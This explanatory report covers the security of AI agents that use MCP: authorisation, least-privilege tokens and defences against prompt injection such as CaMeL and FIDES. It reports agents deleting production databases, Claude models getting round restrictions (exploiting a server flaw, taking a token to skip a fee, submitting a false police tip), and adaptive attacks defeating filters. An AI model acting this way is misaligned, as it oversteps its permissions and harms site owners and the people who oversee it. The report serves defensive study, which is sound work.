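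*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) examines agent actions that exceed what the user authorised. Agents completed the task safely in 74.6% of runs and exceeded their authorisation in 1,315 of 6,864 runs (19%). The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't. Agents may have consulted on different kinds of task, so this doesn't prove that consulting lowered the rate. After running 30 cases three times each, the researchers concluded that the per-run rate is a poor guide to repeated use.

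Scores for tool use can also be noisy. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit of four families of tool-calling tests, which found that repeated runs of the same set-up differed by as much as 18.9 points and that automatic graders disagreed with human judges 18.5% of the time. A vendor's five-point lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence that its agent is better.

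Benchmarks may also be easier than a real deployment because their designers need working servers. The largest effort to run published MCP servers collected 64,611 of them but, even with automated repairs, could test only 37,288 in operation.

### Failures that start in the infrastructure

Some failures begin outside the model. If a server takes too long to answer, the client gives up and reports a timeout, but the server may have carried out the request anyway. This hardly matters for looking up an order, because the client can repeat the lookup.

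Agents can also fail when a tool's schema changes. If the payments team renames an argument, calls that use the old name fail with an error, and the model can usually adapt once it has the new schema. A change that produces no error is more dangerous. Suppose developers switch the unit of an argument called `amount` from cents to euros. An agent working from an old description or a skill that nobody updated would still send 4800 for a €48 payment, and the server would read it as €4,800. Developers can avoid this by putting the unit in the argument's name, as in `amount_cents`, and renaming the argument when its meaning changes.

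An agent can also have too many tools. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected more than 1.3 million tool specifications from 17 marketplaces. A company that connects dozens of servers may give its agent hundreds of tools. Their descriptions take up space in the model's context, and some tools will be hard to tell apart, such as `issue_refund` and `credit_customer`. One remedy is to search for relevant tools first and show the model only those. MCP-Zero, a benchmark for this approach, has 2,797 tools to search. But the search can miss the right tool, and then the model can't choose it.

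The software that runs the agent also affects the result. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven such programs, using five models, on one software task. The choice of program made more difference than whether the agent reached its tools through MCP or a command line. Although the study covered only one task, it gives companies a reason to test the whole system they plan to use, because a model's published score may come from different software.

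Stale state means that the agent acts on information that has changed since it read it. The support agent might read at 10:00 that nobody has refunded order A-1042. An employee refunds it by hand at 10:05, and at 10:10 the agent requests another refund because its context still contains the old record. Waiting for a person to confirm the refund lengthens the time between reading the record and acting on it. The payments server can prevent the error by checking the order again immediately before it pays. Alternatively, the agent can include the record's version number in its request, and the server can reject the request if the record has changed.

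### How a request key prevents a second refund

A timeout costs the shop most when it follows a successful payment, because the client's retry can send the money again. If the shop issued 10,000 refunds a month and lost one reply in a thousand, automatic retries would produce about ten double refunds, even if the model made no mistakes.

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending €48 is not. Developers can make the refund tool safe to repeat by adding a request key, a label that stays the same each time the client retries the same refund:

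```json
{
  "order_id": "A-1042",
  "amount_cents": 4800,
  "request_key": "ticket-5812-refund-1"
}
```

The procedure has four steps:

1. The application creates the key and saves it before the first call.
2. The payments server records the key before it sends any money. Its database accepts each key only once, so two copies of the request that arrive together can't both go ahead.
3. The server sends the €48 and saves the result next to the key.
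4. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the saved result and sends nothing.

If the server crashes between sending the money and saving the result, its record of the key will remain but won't show whether the customer has the money. The server then has to check with the payment provider, or resend the request with the same key if the provider also supports such keys. It should also reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount, since that indicates a mistake.

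The key has to stay the same no matter which layer retries. The `id` of an MCP request won't work because it changes with each retry. A key written by the model is also risky. If the application reports a timeout to the model, the model may start the refund over with a new key, and the server would treat the call as a new refund. The application should therefore create the key and attach it to every attempt at the same refund.

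A request key doesn't help if the first refund was wrong, or if the customer files a second ticket about the same kettle and the agent starts a new refund. The payments server would limit the loss in both cases if it also capped total refunds on each order at the amount the customer paid.

### Deletions without an attacker

In 2025, an AI assistant made by Replit, a company that offers software for building applications, deleted a production database, the live database a business depends on. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case in their introduction and note that the assistant's instructions forbade this. The assistant was able to delete the database anyway because it had the access to do so and the instruction was the only safeguard.

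In April 2026, an agent in the coding editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026) identifies the company as PocketOS in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a post on a programmers' forum. By Smith's account, the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning and used it to reach the production database, and the backups were lost too. Whatever prompted the deletion, it was possible because someone had left a key with that much access where the agent could read it.

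Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database in July after mistaking it for a test one. The headline quotes the model's admission of blame. Backups restored only part of the data. Human programmers have long made the same mistake, and Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted rights.

An agent also reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. Damage on this scale can also happen outside a company's systems. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's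 work in under two minutes, which leaves little time to notice and intervene.

These press reports and the forum post establish that such accidents happen, but not how often. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That count can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents had similar access and did no harm, or how many companies had accidents they didn't disclose.

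### When Claude worked around restrictions

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
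- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool it used for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's code, and found a flaw that let the model run commands. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the fee.

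Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Persistence also lets an agent recover from errors in a long task. An agent should try another way when a tool fails, but it should stop when the obstacle is a rule about who may have the data. Tool developers could make the difference clearer by having servers return separate messages for "temporarily unavailable" and "not permitted". That would help only if the model stops when it receives the second message, and in the fee case the restriction was presumably already clear.

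In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip from a supposed witness. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but according to Anthropic they "did not rule out form submissions". The model should not have sent police a false tip, but the test's designers had given it live access to other people's websites and relied on a list of prohibitions that left out the action it took.

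According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, more than two months after it happened. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) points out that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. A company therefore can't use the report to estimate how often to expect such behaviour. Many of the cases also come from tests, where conditions differed from ordinary use.

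Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. It says the new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them, but those cases were already known.

Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the access to a configuration error. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the open internet. A correct network setting would have kept Claude's intrusions inside the simulation. To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed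 signs of a connection, and found no others as severe.

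## How can an agent be given only the access a task needs?

The damage that a planted ticket, a misplaced decimal point or a stolen token can do depends on what the agent's credentials allow. Security engineers try to limit that damage through least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task requires. Applying this principle to an agent means establishing which agent is acting, for whom, and what it may do at that moment.

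A company can identify its agent correctly and still let the wrong person use it. In a hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies, a company gives an agent that installs software updates broad write access to its computers. Someone outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs, because it has permission to delete files and nothing checks whether the person asking does too.

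A safer rule allows an action only if it is within what the agent may do, what the person behind the request may do and what the current task covers. The shop's support agent may issue refunds, but the customer who wrote ticket 5812 may claim refunds only on their own orders, and the ticket concerns only order A-1042. A refund on any other order should fail, even though the agent is genuine.

To establish who an agent is, the agencies advise giving each one its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of agents and refusing any that aren't listed. A company can then shut off one agent without disturbing the others. Methods for showing whom an agent acts for are less settled. In a February 2026 concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, the US standards agency NIST asked how to handle delegated authority. The paper proposes work and sets no requirements.

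### Three credentials for one refund

Suppose the shop's database holds 200,000 past orders worth €60 on average, and the payments server never refunds more than the customer paid. The shop could give its agent one of three credentials:

- A shared service account is a single login that several programs use. Here it covers every order and never expires.
- A delegated token lets the agent use part of an employee's access. The employee on this ticket is responsible for 500 orders, may refund up to €100 on each, and gives the agent a token that lasts an hour.
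- A task token permits one refund of €48 on order A-1042 and expires after ten minutes.

| Stolen credential | Orders a thief could read | Refunds a thief could send | Most the shop could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 200,000 | 200,000 | €12 million |
| Delegated token | 500 | 500 | €50,000 |
| Task token | 1 | 1 | €48 |

The thief might not receive this money, since refunds normally go back to the card that paid, but the shop would still lose it. The shared account also leaves the least informative log, because every program or person that uses it appears under the same name.

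Limiting how long a credential lasts is no substitute for limiting what it covers. A thief issuing one refund a second with the delegated token would get through all 500 orders in under nine minutes, so cutting the token's life from an hour to ten minutes would save the shop nothing. A ten-minute limit would help much more with the shared account, because it would hold the thief to 600 refunds, worth about €36,000.

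If the agent can get a task token for any order the model names, a planted instruction can make it request one for the wrong order. The shop's own software should instead request the token, using the order number attached to the ticket, after checking that the sender placed that order. This check limits which order the agent can access, but it doesn't confirm that the kettle was cracked.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

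In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for company websites. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, and Drift stored the tokens that kept those connections open.

Google's threat researchers dated the thefts to 8–18 August and counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft later reported that the attacker had been in its GitHub account between March and June, then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

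The thieves used the chat agent's tokens directly, without having to trick the agent or supply a password or second login factor. Salesforce received requests from an application that its customers had approved. The thieves then searched the copied records for credentials to other services. Cloudflare, one of the companies affected, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text of support cases.

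Tokens with narrower permissions would have limited the damage. A company that used Drift only to record website visitors as sales leads did not need to let it read support cases. Shorter-lived tokens would have helped less if Drift stored what was needed to renew them in the same place.

### How an MCP client gets a token

MCP uses OAuth, a standard by which a user or company lets one program act on another service without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues the tokens, and it may be a separate service from the MCP server that accepts them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence, which for the shop's payments server would run as follows:

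1. The client calls the payments server without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of a document about its access rules.
2. The client reads the document and finds out which authorisation server issues tokens for payments.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, for instance by giving a web address that describes the application.
4. The client opens a browser, where an employee logs in and approves the access. The request names the payments server and includes a fingerprint of a secret that the client has just made up.
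5. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The client checks that the code came from the server it expected.
6. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted the code alone could not do this.
7. The client attaches the token to every call, and the payments server checks it every time.

Tokens carry scopes, which are labels for what the holder may do, such as `orders:read`. A label like `refunds:create` would cover every order, but the specification lets a server choose the scopes it demands according to the arguments of a call. The payments server could therefore refuse a refund until the client gets a token for that refund in particular:

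```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="refund:A-1042:4800",
  resource_metadata="https://payments.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The recommended client behaviour works against this. When a client needs another scope, the specification advises requesting it along with all the scopes the client has requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. After 50 refunds, such a client would be requesting a token that covers 50 orders, and the shop's authorisation server would have to refuse the scopes for the earlier orders. Clients also tend to request too much when a server doesn't specify a scope, because the specification's default is then to request every scope the server lists.

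### Why a token must name its service

A client sends its token to the server with every call. If the payments server accepted tokens meant for the helpdesk server, anyone who broke into the helpdesk server could collect incoming tokens and use them to send refunds. MCP therefore requires the client to name the intended server when it requests a token, and each server to reject tokens issued for other servers.

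Restricting a token to one server depends partly on software outside MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that when a client names the server it wants a token for, such as a payments server, the request has an effect only if the authorisation server supports the feature. If the authorisation server ignores the name, the payments server should reject the resulting token. A developer who wants the connection to work may be tempted to remove that check.

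A related mistake is for the payments server to forward the token it received from the client when it calls an outside payment provider to move the money. MCP forbids this, though it would be the simplest option. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the provider may assume the MCP server has already checked the token, and may log the request under the wrong party. A thief could also use one stolen token at both services, and could avoid any refund limit on the MCP server by going straight to the provider.

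The payments server should instead use a separate token that the provider's authorisation server issued to it. The provider can then tell which server is calling but not which employee or agent asked for the refund, so the payments server has to record that itself.

An MCP server that connects many applications to one outside service can create another confused deputy. Suppose the server uses a single identity with the outside service, and an employee has already approved that identity. An attacker registers a new application with the MCP server and gets the employee to click a link. Because of the earlier approval, the outside service skips its consent screen, and the attacker's application receives the access. The MCP server can prevent this by obtaining the employee's consent separately for each application before it contacts the outside service.

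### Five versions of the rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) launched in November 2024 without an authorisation framework, leaving developers to handle authorisation themselves (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). It added a framework based on OAuth in March 2025. The first rules encouraged authorisation servers to let unknown clients register automatically (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which made it easy to connect a new application but gave the server little information about who had written it.

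The June 2025 revision of MCP classified MCP servers as services that accept tokens, separate from the authorisation server that issues them, and gave clients a way to find that authorisation server. It also required clients to name the server each token is intended for, "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens" (Model Context Protocol (2025)).

In November 2025, the maintainers began to recommend a new method in which a client identifies itself with a web address, and the authorisation server fetches a description of the application from that address. An impostor can copy an application's name but can't easily publish a file on its developer's website. The method is weaker for programs that run on the user's own computer, because another local program can pose as the real one when the authorisation server sends back the authorisation code. In July 2026, the maintainers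 deprecated automatic registration, although it still works.

The July version also addresses mix-ups between authorisation servers. A client that uses dozens of MCP servers may rely on several authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one could trick the client into sending that server a code that another had issued. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that this kind of attack is more common where one client connects to many servers, as in MCP. Clients must now check the issuer's name if the response includes it. They must also not reuse their own credentials from one authorisation server with another, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as reinforcing an existing rule.

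Much is still left to choice:

| Measure | Status in the July 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Using authorisation at all | Optional |
| Sending the token with every web request | Required, if the server uses authorisation |
| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Required, if the server uses authorisation |
| Requesting only the scopes needed | Recommended |
| Issuing short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
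| Including the issuer's name in responses | Recommended |
| Letting the company's identity provider decide | Optional extension |

A server with no login can still conform to MCP, and the protocol's login rules don't cover local servers that take their credentials from the computer's settings. Dhamsania advises against loading such credentials once at start-up, because a company can't effectively revoke a token that a running program holds in memory.

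Many servers were built before the new rules existed, and the rules do not update them. A scan by the company Censys in late April 2026 found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet (Kale, 2026, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*). Access to these services depends on their operators' choices, and some presumably require a login, so the count is not the number open to anyone.

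### Company-managed authorisation

In the standard sequence, each employee approves each server. With 200 employees and ten servers, that makes 2,000 approvals, and the company's security team does not control them or see them in one place. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, a Model Context Protocol extension that became stable in June 2026, moves the access decision to the company's identity provider. An employee logs in once. When the AI application needs to use a payments server, for example, it requests a signed grant from the identity provider, which checks the employee's groups and role before issuing it. The application exchanges the grant for an access token at the payments server's own authorisation server, and the employee sees no consent screen. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this also works when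 another company runs the server.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic and Visual Studio Code added it to their applications, and Asana, Atlassian and Figma were among the first to support it on their servers (Model Context Protocol).

The extension controls which employees' agents may reach which servers, but it doesn't by itself limit an agent to one task. An employee who is allowed to issue refunds typically passes that whole permission to the agent, unless the shop adds narrower scopes. Because control is central, one mistake in the policy also affects everyone in a group.

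Contrary to the extension's documentation, revoking an employee's access does not seem to take effect immediately across all clients. In the sequence the documentation describes, the client contacts the identity provider to get a token but not each time it uses one. A token issued at 10:00 could keep working after the company dismisses the employee at 10:05, until the token expires or the payments server receives notice of the change. This is another reason to keep tokens short-lived.

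### Gateways and checks at each call

The joint guidance recommends checking identity and permission at every request, with one central service making the decision. It also recommends that agents prove their identity again before each privileged call, and that credentials expire when the job is done. These ideas come from "zero trust", an approach NIST set out in 2020 that gives a program no special trust for being inside the company network. NIST separates the component that decides on a request from the one that enforces the decision. In a company's agent infrastructure, the gateway is the natural place for enforcement.

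Suppose the shop lowers its automatic refund limit from €100 to €50 at noon because of a wave of false claims. If the system checked the agent's permissions only at nine o'clock, the agent would keep issuing €90 refunds until someone restarted it. A gateway that checks every call with the central service would apply the new limit to the next refund.

Each server can instead enforce its own rules. Dhamsania considers this suitable for a single internal tool, but once a company has more than a handful of servers, consistency depends on every developer getting the checks right. A gateway applies the same rules everywhere and can also check every server's tool descriptions for changes after approval, like the one in the WhatsApp attack. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with minimal access even for traffic that never leaves its network.

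A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. If an agent can also reach the payments server directly, a planted instruction or a careless configuration can lead it to bypass every check. The server should therefore accept only tokens issued to the gateway. MCP forbids passing tokens along, so the gateway needs its own token for each server behind it. Since it has or can obtain access to all of them, it is as attractive to attackers as the orchestration platforms they broke into in 2026. The central decision service is also a weak point, because if it fails, the shop must either stop all refunds or let them through unchecked.

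A gateway also cannot determine why the agent made a call, so a fraudulent refund below the limit still gets through. Rules about where data may flow, covered in the next section, address part of that problem.

### Does the July 2026 version leave more to developers?

Kale, who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues that its July version "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". That version replaces sessions with identifiers that pass through the model's text, and Kale warns that anyone who can read or plant an identifier there can use it as a credential.

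The November 2025 version already required a token with all requests, "even if they are part of the same logical session" (Model Context Protocol), so the older rules did not rely on sessions to control access. A server that trusted a session identifier alone was already insecure, because an attacker could steal the identifier. The current best-practice guide forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of identity, so Kale's stolen credential works only on a server that breaks this rule.

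But some protection depended on sessions. The July revision removed a function that listed a client's long-running tasks because, without sessions, a server could not safely limit the list to the right client. Developers who had relied on sessions to keep users apart now have to separate them in their own code. The guide recommends, but does not require, storing each identifier with the user's identity, taken from the verified token, so that a stolen identifier fails for anyone else.

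Even that measure fails if the agent uses a shared account. The payments server would record every customer's unfinished refund under the support agent's account. A planted instruction could then make the agent use another customer's identifier, and the check would pass because both customers' refunds are recorded under that account. A token that identifies the customer or the order would prevent this.

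Kale is right that developers have more to build, but mistakenly implies that the protocol used to do this work for them. The July version changes little for a server that already checked the token on every call. A server that checked it only when a session opened was already breaking the rules, and now that sessions are gone, it has no check until its developers write one.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

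Thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, after months inside its systems, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that Binance's account includes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. Together these helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October.

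In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal thinks the AI tool was the only new element of the hack and that the other steps needed no AI. An intruder with an employee's login can hijack an internal agent without prompt injection, by using it as the employee would. If the agent can reach more than the employee can, the intruder gains that extra access.

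*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. Short-lived tokens offer limited protection against an intruder who stays for months, because a compromised laptop can keep requesting new ones. What the internal AI tool may do for each employee matters more, as does whether it can act on other people's machines. Narrow permissions would not have stopped the fake interview or the tampered download, so we can't conclude that they would have prevented the theft.

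### Low-risk tasks only

Besides recommending narrow access, the joint guidance advises companies to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" until security practices, tests and standards mature. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since ordinary software may do it with less risk, or the company may be able to drop the task.

Read strictly, this advice would rule out most of the support agent's work, because refunds move money and tickets contain names and addresses. The agent could perhaps suggest answers to general questions about delivery times. But the guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which an agent limited to harmless tasks would hardly need. It can therefore be read as advising companies to start agents on harmless tasks and add these controls for anything beyond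 them. The guidance leaves companies to classify actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

The shop might follow the advice by having the agent draft refunds and an employee check and issue them. At two minutes each, 10,000 refunds a month would take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. If an hour of the employee's time costs €30, each check costs €1. Checking €48 refunds then pays for itself if the employee stops at least one wrongful refund per 48 checks.

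That calculation assumes a mistake costs at most €48, which is true only if the agent's access is limited to what the task token allows. With the shared account, one successful attack could cost far more, so the check would be worth paying €1 per refund if no refund could go through without the employee's action. But a thief who stole the shared account could bypass the check by going straight to the payments server. The shop should therefore narrow the access first, and then decide which refunds are worth an employee's time.

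## Can a system be designed so that hostile text cannot cause harm?

Narrow permissions can't stop an agent from misusing access that its task requires. Suppose the shop lets its support agent search past tickets to see how employees settled similar claims. To answer ticket 5812, the agent then has to read other customers' messages and write to the customer who sent the ticket. If that customer has planted instructions in the ticket, the agent may copy other people's names and addresses into its reply. A token narrow enough to prevent this would also stop the agent from doing its job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which particular actions a company has authorised.

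A company can avoid giving one agent this combination of abilities, or it can build the agent so that outside text never determines which tools it calls. The strongest designs can guarantee that hostile text won't add an action to a task, but a customer can still give the agent false information.

### Avoiding the dangerous combination

The leak above has all three elements of the "lethal trifecta": private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that MCP makes this combination easy to create by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. GitHub's MCP server supplied all three by itself. Vendors can fix leaks in their own products, but they can't protect users who put tools together themselves, so Willison advises those users never to combine all three.

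Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- processing untrusted input
- reaching sensitive systems or private data
- changing something or communicating with the outside

An agent that needs all three should not run without human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's rule covers more than Willison's because it counts changes the agent makes as well as messages it sends. A fraudulent refund breaks Meta's rule even if no data leaves the company.

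The support agent has all three abilities, and the shop would lose something by removing any of them.

| Ability removed | What the shop could do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Have customers pick the order and the problem from menus | Claims that don't fit a menu |
| Sensitive access | Let the agent see only public delivery and returns information | Refunds, and answers about particular orders |
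| Acting or sending | Have the agent draft replies and refunds for an employee to send | Much of the time the agent saves |

A session ends when the application clears the model's context. Meta also lets an agent change its abilities within a session. For example, the agent can research on the web, then permanently switch off outside communication before it opens internal systems. Clearing the context doesn't help if the agent saves notes, because a note written after reading a hostile web page can carry the page's instructions into the next session.

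Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes and that people may approve requests without reading them. The rule also depends on what a company classifies as sensitive. For example, an agent that reads the web and posts on the shop's public account handles no private data, yet hostile text could make it announce a false product recall.

### Why filters and training give no guarantee

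Companies that can't give up any of the three abilities often try to make prompt injection less likely to work by training the model, labelling outside text or filtering it. *CommandSans* describes a filter that removes every instruction addressed to an AI system from tool results, whether or not it is malicious. The filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 34% to 3% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which researchers plant attacks in 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

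An attacker will look for wording that a filter misses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to make a model break its rules). In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. They assumed an attacker with considerable resources, so the result doesn't mean that filters are useless against cruder attempts.

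Newer models are much better at resisting the benchmark's attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attack cases per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without added defences, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark. They cite a public competition, reported in March 2026, in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company can solve and move on from.

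### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the ticket

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, does not depend on a model recognising an attack. It builds on a design with two models that Willison proposed in 2023, and it has three parts:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes the whole plan as a short program. It never sees what the tools return.
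2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts the values that the plan asks for. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the company's policies before every call.

For the shop, a simplified plan might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(5812)
item = ask_quarantined_model(
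    "Which item is damaged?", ticket.text, output=ItemName)
order = get_order(ticket.verified_order_id)
if item in order.items:
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price_of(item))
    reply_to_ticket(5812, "We have refunded your item.")
```

If the ticket contains instructions to refund 20 other orders, only the quarantined model reads them, and it can't call `issue_refund`. The worst it can do is output the wrong item.

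Hostile text can still do damage by supplying a wrong value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that DeepMind's researchers found this weakness in the original two-model design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can substitute another address without changing any step of the plan.

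CaMeL deals with this by tracking where data comes from. Suppose order A-1042 also includes a €90 toaster, and a hostile ticket makes the quarantined model name the toaster instead of the kettle. The interpreter has marked `item` as coming from the ticket, and the price inherits that mark because the plan used `item` to look it up. A policy can therefore block the refund or refer it to an employee. But the price inherits the same mark when an honest customer names the kettle, so the shop has to decide which values it will accept from customers. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that writing and maintaining such policies is a burden.

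Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its plan allows, and only trusted information shapes the plan. Untrusted text can still influence which branch of the plan runs. For example, a customer can trigger the refund branch of a shop's plan by lying about a cracked kettle. Tracking the data's origin can't prevent this because the shop wants the customer's claim to affect the outcome.

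The guarantee has several conditions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) states that the design trusts the user's request, the system's instructions and the output of some tools. The planning model also reads tool descriptions, so CaMeL wouldn't stop an attack through a poisoned description, such as the one on WhatsApp. The interpreter must also track data correctly, but Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the existing one may keep treating a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determines whether the program changes it.

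CaMeL checks policies while the plan is running, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the plan before it starts. It converts the plan into a map of possible states, and a model checker examines every path for actions that break rules about their order. One such rule is that an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident team has approved. If the plan omits the approval, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe plans.

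Published accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from CaMeL and similar defences at up to 30% on the same benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. A CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in the plan, so it cannot add a step after an unexpected result as an ordinary agent can.

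### FIDES: checking labels before each call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind.

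This would stop the leak at the start of this section. Suppose Ben wrote ticket 5812 and Ana wrote an earlier ticket that the agent looked up. The permitted readers of a reply based on both are

{staff, Ben} ∩ {staff, Ana} = {staff}

Ben isn't in that set, so a policy that checks recipients would block the reply. It would also block a harmless reply if the agent had used Ana's ticket only to find out how long a refund takes, because FIDES doesn't measure how much of Ana's information the reply contains.

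A separate policy allows consequential actions such as refunds only if no untrusted text has entered the planning model's context. FIDES therefore stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The planning model can also open the variable and read the text, but its context then counts as untrusted and it can no longer issue refunds without approval.

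FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. If the quarantined model may reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the customer reports damage, the answer can't carry an instruction, so a company may choose to let it influence a refund. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

The confidentiality guarantee covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent contacts the courier only about customers with an unpaid bill, the courier can infer that each customer it is contacted about has one. The guarantee also assumes that the company has labelled its data correctly and that the user, the model's configuration and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A hostile email could still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary.

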